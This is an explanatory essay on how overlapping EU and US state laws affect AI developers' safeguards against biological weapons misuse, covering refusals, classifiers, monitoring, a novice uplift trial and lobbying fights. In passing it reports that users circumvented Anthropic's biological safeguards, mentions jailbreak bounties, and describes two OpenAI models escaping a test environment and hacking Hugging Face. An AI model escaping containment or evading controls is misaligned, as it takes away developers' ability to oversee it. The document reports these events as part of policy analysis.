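# Whether regulatory fragmentation weakens or strengthens AI safeguards against biological misuse

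## AI safeguards against biological misuse and the rules that cover them

Biological misuse of AI means using an AI model to help make or release a biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, use safeguards such as refusals, automated filters, identity checks and monitoring to stop their models from giving such help. A developer usually sells the same model in many places. By late 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each had a law on how developers must handle catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and the US federal government ran a voluntary testing programme. This is an example of regulatory fragmentation, in which several governments regulate one activity with rules that differ, duplicate one another or leave gaps. Lawmakers, developers and researchers disagree about whether fragmentation weakens or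 strengthens the safeguards.

### What developers guard against

The knowledge and tools used in medicine can also help someone cause an outbreak, and this was true long before AI. Researchers now use AI to design DNA sequences and proteins for new drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that some scientists and companies argue people could use the same abilities to cause harm. The briefing also gives reasons for doubt, because a design does nothing until someone physically makes it and tests it, and it may not work.

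Developers worry that a model could help novices make known weapons and skilled people make new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a threshold for each case in its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if a person with only basic technical training could get substantial help from it in producing a chemical or biological weapon of a known kind. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, for which the model would have to replace expertise that few people have.

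### The safeguards

Work on safeguards begins before release with capability tests. Experts probe the model and automated tests score it to measure how much it could help a malicious user. Anthropic tests the underlying model without its product protections, so the result shows how much help a user could get if those protections failed. The result determines which protections the model gets.

Developers use refusal training to teach the model itself to decline dangerous requests while still answering students and vaccine researchers, who may use much the same words. Some dangerous requests still get through. In cybersecurity, for example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81% of a set of prohibited requests when working as a coding agent without added protection. The rate for biology may well be different, but few developers would rely on refusals alone.

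Developers therefore add classifiers, separate automated filters that check what the user types and what the model writes, and block exchanges that look like weapons work. OpenAI pays outsiders to look for weaknesses in these filters. According to the Congressional Research Service, its latest competition offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats ChatGPT's biological safeguards across many questions.

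Anthropic's filters on Claude Sonnet 5.5 target help with known weapons. The safeguards on the more capable Opus 5.5 also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm, so they hinder legitimate scientists. The usual solution is to give verified users access with fewer restrictions. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 has the broad restrictions and is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences and goes mainly to users in Anthropic's trusted access programmes.

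Account monitoring covers behaviour over time, whereas a classifier may assess only a single exchange. A developer can notice a series of questions that are harmless individually but worrying together, and can suspend the account. Monitoring is needed because people do get past the earlier safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had circumvented its biological safeguards, including those that block people from certain regions. It described these users as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

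The other safeguards depend on protecting the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model with no classifier and no account, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. Developers of closed models therefore guard the weights against theft. Developers of open-weight models publish them, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Once a model's weights are published, no developer can impose a filter on every copy.

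### How much help models give

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks of four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together with the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI models, but no instruction in the laboratory work. Each worked alone on five tasks that together approximate the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and assessors judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

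Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within chance. But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps of each task. The researchers pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

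The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn an untrained person into a competent virologist in one summer. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The design also simplified the work and left out acquiring materials, and Hong and colleagues caution against reading the result as a worst-case estimate. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial did not test that safeguard. Most importantly, the trial used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which developers have since replaced several times.

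Anthropic already treats one of the successors, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold. In its summary of the model's September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, the company groups Opus 5.5 with earlier models that it had "conservatively" placed there. This does not contradict the trial, because Hong and colleagues measured what older models did for novices, while Anthropic made a precautionary judgement about a newer one. The company wrote of Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold.

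Anthropic places Opus 5.5 below the higher threshold because expert testers found it weak at producing new ideas and prone to scientific errors that a non-specialist would miss. The model may be only slightly below it. In the system card for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called the same judgement much less clear than before and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. The case for safeguards therefore depends more on rising capability and wide uncertainty than on demonstrated harm.

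### The rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including biological weapons. Developers can show compliance by following the Act's Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code, while Meta declined and must show compliance by other means. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, according to a comparison of the laws by METR, which evaluates frontier models.

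California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and report serious incidents to the state.

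New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the California law but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reporting.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The act adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. It takes effect at the start of 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

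The federal government has no comparable statute and relies on voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from the unit's parent institute, NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also reported more than 40 completed evaluations, often of models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Biosecurity is one of the unit's stated priorities. Its independence has come into question. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published in November, its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

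### Process rules and prescribed safeguards

The four laws mostly require developers to follow a process, and leave them to choose the steps they take to reduce risk. None orders a developer to run a classifier on biology questions or to check researchers' credentials. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared enacted laws, pending bills and voluntary commitments and found the same four duties throughout: keep a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the model's risks and take steps to reduce them.

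AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon in its definition of catastrophic risk. The developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations when a model crosses one, and reviews whether those mitigations are adequate. If a company's framework says that any model at its lower biological threshold will have real-time classifiers, the company must do so, and California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company can change that commitment, and must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, but the statute sets no minimum level of biological protection for the new version.

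Audits follow the same pattern. METR reads the Illinois requirement as a check on whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and notes that the act does not direct the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. The EU Code goes further. A signatory must justify to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and must secure the model against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, but the developer still designs the biological safeguards.

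Legislators had political and technical reasons to regulate process rather than require specific safeguards. California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch" successor built on transparency. CSIS observes that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did. There is also no settled way to measure how much a model helps with biological misuse, and NIST is taking comments on CAISI's draft guidance on the subject until 22 February 2027. A statute that named a particular filter or test score could be out of date within a year.

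Governments can control access to models directly. According to CSIS, a federal export control directive of 12 June 2026 blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That directive was an exception. Process rules change safeguards indirectly, by making a company write down its plans, exposing those plans to outsiders and punishing the company for departing from them. The number of laws that apply to a model is therefore a poor guide to how well protected it is.

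### Conflict, duplication and gaps

People who criticize or defend regulatory fragmentation may mean different things by it. Rules can conflict, duplicate one another, or leave gaps.

Rules conflict when obeying one means breaking another. If one government required a developer to keep identity records for everyone with access to advanced biology functions, and another prohibited keeping them, the developer would have to run separate versions, leave one of the markets or give up the safeguard. Such a conflict could directly weaken protection by making a useful measure illegal somewhere. Current laws make such conflicts unlikely because they let developers choose their own measures, and SB 53 allows a company to redact published documents where another state or federal law requires it.

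From January 2027, a single serious incident could require one company to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's Department of Financial Services, two Illinois authorities and the European AI Office, on several different deadlines. This duplication takes staff time but doesn't change the filter that users encounter. How much it harms safeguards depends on which staff do the reporting. It may also help, since one authority can notice what another missed.

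Lawyers describe the duplication among the three state laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses that the laws share the "same core regulatory template", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions fit, because a company owes nearly identical duties to separate offices. An equivalence clause, under which meeting one government's rule counts as meeting another's, could remove much of this repeated work.

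It would not address gaps, which are activities that no rule covers. Most of SB 53's duties do not apply to developers with revenue below $500 million, however capable their models. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation. Federal policy on DNA orders does not close this gap either, because it applies to DNA suppliers and their customers and not necessarily to AI developers.

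Gaps in coverage matter more for biological misuse than for most regulated harms because someone looking for help needs only one capable model without safeguards. Better protection at the large companies may lead that person to use another developer's model. A single national law would leave the same gap if it kept the same thresholds. Overlapping laws can sometimes narrow the gap. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and the AI Office can designate smaller models, so European rules can cover developers that the state laws miss, provided they sell in Europe.

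## The case for one set of rules

Calls for a single American rule on AI models predate the state laws. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, argued that regulation of the models themselves should come from the federal government. Many supporters cite cost or competition with China, but some also claim that uniform rules would make models safer.

For biological misuse, the safety argument for one set of rules has four premises. First, few people can build and test the safeguards, and the same people do the compliance work. Second, another set of rules with similar aims gives them more work but adds little protection. Third, if rules differ between jurisdictions, developers can base themselves where the rules are least strict. Fourth, judging a biological threat requires classified information and expertise that states don't have. If all four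 premises are true, one set of rules, preferably federal, would produce better safeguards than several.

### Staff time and duplicated duties

Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, argues that overlapping rules divert skilled staff from safety work to compliance paperwork. He writes in CyberScoop's *AI doesn’t care if it’s in California or Texas. It just runs* that teams spend more time tracking state requirements "than building the controls that matter most", but he gives no figures and is writing about AI companies in general.

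The claim holds for biology only if compliance takes up the time of the people who run biological tests and tune the filters. Some compliance work probably does. A lawyer can file an incident report, but explaining why a model falls below a biological threshold takes someone who understands the tests, so hiring more lawyers would not free up that person's time.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, make a different claim about diversion in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They argue that mandatory assessments of "catastrophic" harms could draw attention away from routine safety problems that affect more people. Biological misuse is one of those catastrophic harms, so their argument is a reason for small developers to spend less effort on it. It doesn't support the idea that uniform rules would free staff to work on biological safeguards.

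In August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to California's governor that the EU Code of Practice already imposed duties similar to many that California was considering (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

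Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that such duties do much good even when developers face only one set of them. They argue that a malicious developer could satisfy them by building a compliance department. They wrote that the RAISE Act, then awaiting the New York governor's decision, lacked "a single provision" that strengthened protection against harmful use. Yet they also quote the bill's requirement that developers "implement appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If procedures do not improve safety, a national set of procedures would not either, but a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls for a national standard on model transparency.

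The premises about staff time and duplication also conflict. A second law that closely matches the first adds little protection, but it also adds little work, because the developer can file much the same document twice. A law that differs takes more staff time and is more likely to cover a risk the first one misses. The case for one set of rules is strongest where laws require the same safeguards but differ in their definitions, forms and deadlines.

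### Weaker jurisdictions and classified knowledge

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where or how to operate in order to fall under weaker rules. Kirkwood claims in CyberScoop that large organisations gravitate towards the most favourable jurisdictions and design their practices around the minimum requirements, while small companies often have to meet several sets of requirements at once. Attackers then look for the weakest point. In the letter to the governor, Lehane made the milder prediction that a liability regime could push start-ups out of California.

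State Senator Scott Wiener had already rejected a similar prediction in 2024, when OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. In a reply reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Wiener called the claim that companies would leave California a "tired argument" that the industry had used before.

The premise about classified knowledge has more support. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, lists resources that the federal government has and companies lack: classified intelligence, secure computing and experts in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Lehane's letter describes testing that draws on such resources as something "a state simply cannot do". *Kevin Frazier Testimony*, submitted in writing to a House committee, also gives national security as a reason for federal control of rules on frontier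 models.

A state health department or attorney general is unlikely to know which pathogens foreign weapons programmes are working on, and that knowledge would help a tester decide which model abilities matter most. But none of the three state laws requires officials to run such tests, and all three leave assessment to developers. The states' likely lack of this knowledge is therefore a good reason for the federal government to test models, but a much weaker reason to stop states from requiring disclosure and audits. Wiener also noted that Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, had endorsed SB 1047.

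### An act of Congress

Congress could create uniform rules by passing a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to set a minimally burdensome national standard, according to the blog stephenvantran (2026).

Andreessen Horowitz also wants Congress to act, and makes a constitutional argument for it. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts have held that this power also implies a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, even when Congress has passed no law. Under one test, a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefit.

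The main recent precedent concerns pork. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling meat from cruelly confined pigs. Farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and they could pass at least some of the cost to customers. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack most of these options:

- A developer cannot reliably keep a model out of one state, because customers elsewhere may build it into products that people use there. An open-weight developer has no control at all over where people run the model.
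- A company cannot assess or disclose a model's risks for New York alone.
- Many users pay nothing, so there may be no price to raise.

An article in Lawfare adds that developers do not train a separate model for each state, so one state's rule on training can change the product for the whole country.

This argument holds for some biological safeguards but is doubtful for others. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the model itself, so it affects every user. Filters, identity checks and account monitoring operate outside the model, so a company that runs its own service could set them differently by location, much as Anthropic already blocks some regions. The pork case is also an unhelpful precedent for the firm, since the court upheld the law and held that compliance costs alone did not make the burden excessive.

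A successful lawsuit would remove a state's rule but wouldn't create a national one, so a uniform standard still depends on Congress. Perault and Ramaswamy propose that Congress govern the national market for models and leave states to police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud. Under that division, the federal government would set the rules on developers' biological safeguards.

### Reverse federalism

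OpenAI has pursued a national standard through the states. Under what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", large states pass matching laws until these amount to one. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (May 2026) described this as a backup plan, adopted because the industry's push for federal legislation was foundering. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that the company had influenced the California and New York laws and was hiring more staff for state policy.

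Lehane (2026) set out the approach in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* on 15 July, nine days after Illinois enacted SB 315. He credits California with the disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with independent verification. He asks other states to keep to the same core of published safety frameworks and risk assessments, along with incident reports and audits.

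Lehane then warns against going further. He writes that legislators often add provisions to win votes, and that without discipline the result would be "policy creep" and a patchwork that regulators would struggle to enforce and consumers would find confusing. It would also use up resources that "would be better invested in safety", and he expects small firms and start-ups to suffer most. He adds that states should not manage major national security risks or, in effect, make national security decisions for the whole country. He would leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems.

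Both warnings are about laws that states might pass. Lehane praises the three existing laws and does not claim that they have taken anyone away from safety work. He stresses the harm to small companies, but California's law exempts them from most of its duties. The federal tests he describes are for cyber risks, and he does not mention biology. He argues for a national standard partly on safety grounds and partly as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI.

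In its June blueprint, OpenAI also calls for preemption, asking Congress to build on the duties in the three state laws and then override state laws on the same risks. The plan would make CAISI, the federal testing unit, permanent and eventually require the most capable models to go through its tests before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The commentator thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that trading federal duties for preemption could be acceptable in principle if the details were good. The plan differs from the White House's proposal mainly in how much a developer would have to do once the state laws were gone.

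All three states already let developers comply by meeting a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm judges that the states' common template "has effectively become a national standard". Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. Developers could therefore avoid much of the duplicated work without preemption of state law, provided the federal standard was no weaker.

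Lehane's position has since changed. In August 2026, a month after two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during development and tighter cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The following month, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place" and endorsed four more California bills, including one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI was asking one state to move ahead of the others, which is hard to reconcile with July's warning about policy creep.

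### The complaint about start-ups

A more common complaint about the patchwork is the cost of compliance, which has little to do with biological safeguards. Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026), in *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, describe PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and spent more than $344,000 per deployment project before it closed. Their other examples are hiring tools that must satisfy separate rules in California, Colorado and New York City, and California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements, which they say cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year.

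These costs may be a good reason to simplify the rules for such products. But a three-person company selling a hiring tool has no biological testing programme for paperwork to interrupt. The large totals often cited in this debate, such as the 1,200 AI bills that Richardson and Tanenblatt count in state legislatures in 2025, are also weak evidence of a burden on biological safeguards, because only a few state laws deal with catastrophic risk from frontier models. Even Andreessen Horowitz, in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, says that state laws would pull start-up engineers away from "product development and monetization", and does not mention safety work there.

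Uniform rules would not necessarily help start-ups either. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter duties OpenAI wanted in California could, if they eventually applied to more developers, become a "moat" protecting established companies. A federal law with the same duties and scope would cost a small developer about as much, so the strictness and scope of the rules can matter more to a start-up than the number of governments that have them.

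### Strict states and lax states

Supporters of uniform rules make two complaints that are hard to combine. The first is that a single strict state governs everyone. a16z warns in *Who Regulates AI* that a state such as California or Texas "could set the rules for the nation". The second, made by Kirkwood, is that large companies gravitate to wherever the rules are weakest. Only one of these complaints can be true of a given developer and a given safeguard, because a developer that applies California's rule everywhere has not escaped it.

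The complaint about strict states applies when a developer needs customers in the strict state, separate versions would be expensive, and the law covers products sold there wherever the company has its offices. The RAISE bill that Perault and Ramaswamy criticized covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a developer selling there could not have avoided it by moving staff to Texas. The leading closed developers seem to meet these conditions, although they are the sort of large company that Kirkwood expects to shop around among jurisdictions.

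Arbitrage is more plausible for a developer that can forgo customers in the strict state, stay below a revenue threshold or cheaply apply different filters in different places. Some developers may ignore the law. Lehane wrote that Chinese companies are "unlikely to abide by US state laws". Their noncompliance would matter for biological misuse because anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad. A federal statute might not reach those companies either.

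If a strict state sets the rule for everyone, people in lax states get the stronger safeguards too. One can still object that Californians should not govern Texans, but this would not weaken the safeguards. If developers move to lax states, a uniform rule improves protection only if it is stricter than the rules in those states. Setting it at the lowest existing level would remove the reason to move, but it would also lower protection in stricter states.

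### The Illinois liability bill

A dispute in Illinois in 2026 showed how a bill could both promote uniformity and weaken developers' responsibilities. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February, and OpenAI supported it. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not have been liable if its model helped someone use a biological weapon to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a transparency report and publish and follow a safety protocol. The protection would have covered harm the developer caused through negligence, but not harm it caused intentionally or recklessly.

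The bill also contained equivalence clauses like those Lehane had asked California for. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the EU code or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The models did not have to do well in that evaluation. Compliance with another state's similar framework also counted, and the act would lapse once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

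Anthropic opposed the bill, which it called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and backed a rival, SB 3261. Legal scholars also criticized it. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the state of mind of whoever caused the harm, so the bill's test of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement.

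A developer can comply with the state laws by following a weak framework of its own, so liability for damages after a biological attack may be its strongest legal reason to strengthen its safeguards. SB 3444 would have removed much of that incentive.

In May OpenAI disowned the liability provision. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, OpenAI's representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company had supported the bill as a path to "harmonization with emerging national standards" and had been silent on liability. The equivalence clauses make that motive believable, but the claim of silence is less convincing. OpenAI had testified for a bill whose central provision was the liability shield, and Cunningham had described the bill as the company's initiative. A spokesperson had also defended its approach in April as a way to reduce the risk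 of serious harm.

OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. SB 315 became law in July with its requirement that developers have an outside auditor. SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from lawsuits after a biological attack, never left committee, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page records its last action on 22 May. SB 315 brought Illinois closer to rules elsewhere, as SB 3444 would have.

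## The case for several regimes

Defenders of state AI laws accept that these laws cost money. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, calls the expense "a rounding error" for the few rich companies that laws such as SB 53 cover. He wants Congress to set a minimum and let states go further.

The claim that several regimes produce better safeguards relies on three mechanisms. The first is a political ratchet, in which each legislature starts from the last state's law and adds to it. The second is redundancy, in which one enforcer acts where another does not. The third is experiment, in which states try different rules, and others copy the ones that work and drop the rest. All three improve safeguards more if companies apply a strict state's rule everywhere.

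### From disclosure to outside testing

California enacted the first of these laws in September 2025. SB 53 is a disclosure law that usually gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act followed in December with a 72-hour deadline. In July 2026 Illinois added a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. In *The State AI Law War*, the California lawyer Tokmakov (2026) writes that the shift from self-reporting to third-party auditing took roughly ten months, and calls this the ratchet "working exactly as designed".

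States also copied smaller changes. Early bills defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths. California lowered the threshold to 50 in the final text of SB 53 and added loss of control over a model to the list of risks. New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill later adopted both changes, according to CSIS. The lower threshold means the definition covers smaller biological attacks.

The Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill on 23 July 2026, state senator Will Brownsberger (2026) announced in *Economic Development Bill*. The bill would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risk every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. These evaluators would examine the model itself, whereas an Illinois auditor will check whether a developer followed its own framework. The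 Massachusetts evaluators could measure how much a model helps with a biological weapon, which none of the three enacted state laws requires an outsider to do. An older Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, would only have made developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

The proposal may not survive. The House voted 148 to 2 for its own version of the economic bill, which has no rules on frontier AI, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the versions since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026) writes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that they had not agreed as of 3 December. The bill lapses if they have not finished when the session ends on 5 January 2027.

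Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it. In August OpenAI urged the negotiators to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). The proposal's sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, said that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in, according to Moberg's *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (2026).

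### Anthropic's strategy

Anthropic is pushing for successively tougher state laws. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED in July 2026 that the transparency laws of 2025 were an important start, but that disclosure and companies' own reports are no longer enough for the most powerful systems. He made the same point to Politico that month. Tokmakov says the theory behind the strategy is that each state will go further than the last and raise standards across the whole field.

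Anthropic's earlier statements were less favourable to state law. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations". It supported the bill because it did not expect AI development to pause until the federal government acted. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed any federal override of state law unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

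Anthropic can prefer one federal law and still want strong state laws until it gets one, and each tougher state law makes a weak federal replacement harder to defend. But it thinks the federal government, and not the states, should be able to block the release of an unsafe model, although Fernandez told WIRED that this was an evolving conversation.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tougher rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Fernandez replies that he finds it hard to imagine a start-up reaching the laws' $500 million revenue threshold. WIRED's Maxwell Zeff is less sure, and names Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral as rivals that have raised billions of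 dollars and could soon cross it.

Anthropic made a version of the commercial argument in 2025, when it wrote that without SB 53, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. A company that already pays for biological testing gains when its rivals must pay for it too. This helps explain why a ratchet might work, since at least one large developer has a reason to support each new law. The ratchet may be limited, though, because the same company has much less reason to support a duty it neither meets nor expects to meet.

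### What legislators took out

The bills that failed or were narrowed are the main evidence against a ratchet. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to test some models for safety before release and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

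Newsom gave a different objection in his veto message, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That is a serious concern for biology, but SB 53 did not resolve it. Legislators dropped a draft provision that would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk.

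New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had enacted SB 53, and that version was tougher in several ways than the law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December. The final text dropped protections for whistleblowers and coverage of cheaper "distilled" models, which developers train on the output of larger ones. OpenAI had pressed Hochul to align the bill with California's law, according to Tokmakov. The signed law is roughly as strict as California's, with a few stricter duties left from the original bill.

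Outside scrutiny of developers shows the pattern most clearly, because the idea came up in all five bills.

| Bill | Outside scrutiny proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Third-party auditors, with legal duties of their own | Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Mandatory outside evaluator, added in July 2025 | Legislators removed it; developers must disclose whether they use one |
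| New York RAISE Act | Mandatory outside evaluation in the first version | Removed after fierce opposition; disclosure only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | Became law in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | Independent evaluators every four months | Still in negotiation in December 2026 |

CSIS finds that the enacted bills mirrored industry practice and that the most burdensome proposals failed. It calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator" among the parties. It also doubts that the similarity between the laws comes from one government exporting its rules to the rest. The same few companies, and many of the same experts and campaign groups, helped draft the laws on both sides of the Atlantic.

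States can also weaken a law after passing it. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 act against discrimination by AI systems with a narrower one before the original had taken effect. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had pressed for changes, according to Fortune (2026). The act did not deal with catastrophic risk, but legislatures could weaken the frontier laws in the same way.

On balance, the record looks more like convergence on what leading developers already do than movement towards the strictest standard. The main exception is Illinois, whose legislature required outside audits less than a year after California and New York had dropped mandatory outside evaluation. OpenAI's position also changed once laws were in place. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had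 signed it, then backed the stronger New York and Illinois laws. But Illinois acted with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Massachusetts is a harder test, because its proposal goes further and two of the largest developers oppose it.

Convergence can still improve biological safeguards at companies that lag behind. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism. A law that makes the leaders' practice compulsory requires more of the other four, if it covers them. It mostly discourages the leaders from weakening their safeguards, but only weakly, since they can rewrite their own frameworks. So far the states have increased reporting and checking more than they have strengthened safeguards.

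### A second enforcer

Weinberg argues that independent regulators cover gaps that a single regulator would leave. A second regulator does this only if it enforces a different rule or is more willing to act, and the three state laws are too similar to count as different rules.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether California, New York or Illinois law would require a report of an event like the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026. All three states define a reportable incident identically, so an event that falls outside one state's definition falls outside all three. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the incident also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold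 and Llerena, both lawyers, thought it unclear whether the attack met this test. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency services official, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

A biological near miss could fall outside the reporting requirements of all three states for the same reason. Suppose a user gets past a model's filters and obtains usable instructions for making a pathogen, but the developer closes the account before anyone is hurt. None of the laws would clearly require a report, because there was no harm and the model did not deceive its developer. Identical definitions save companies work, but they also remove much of the benefit of a second authority.

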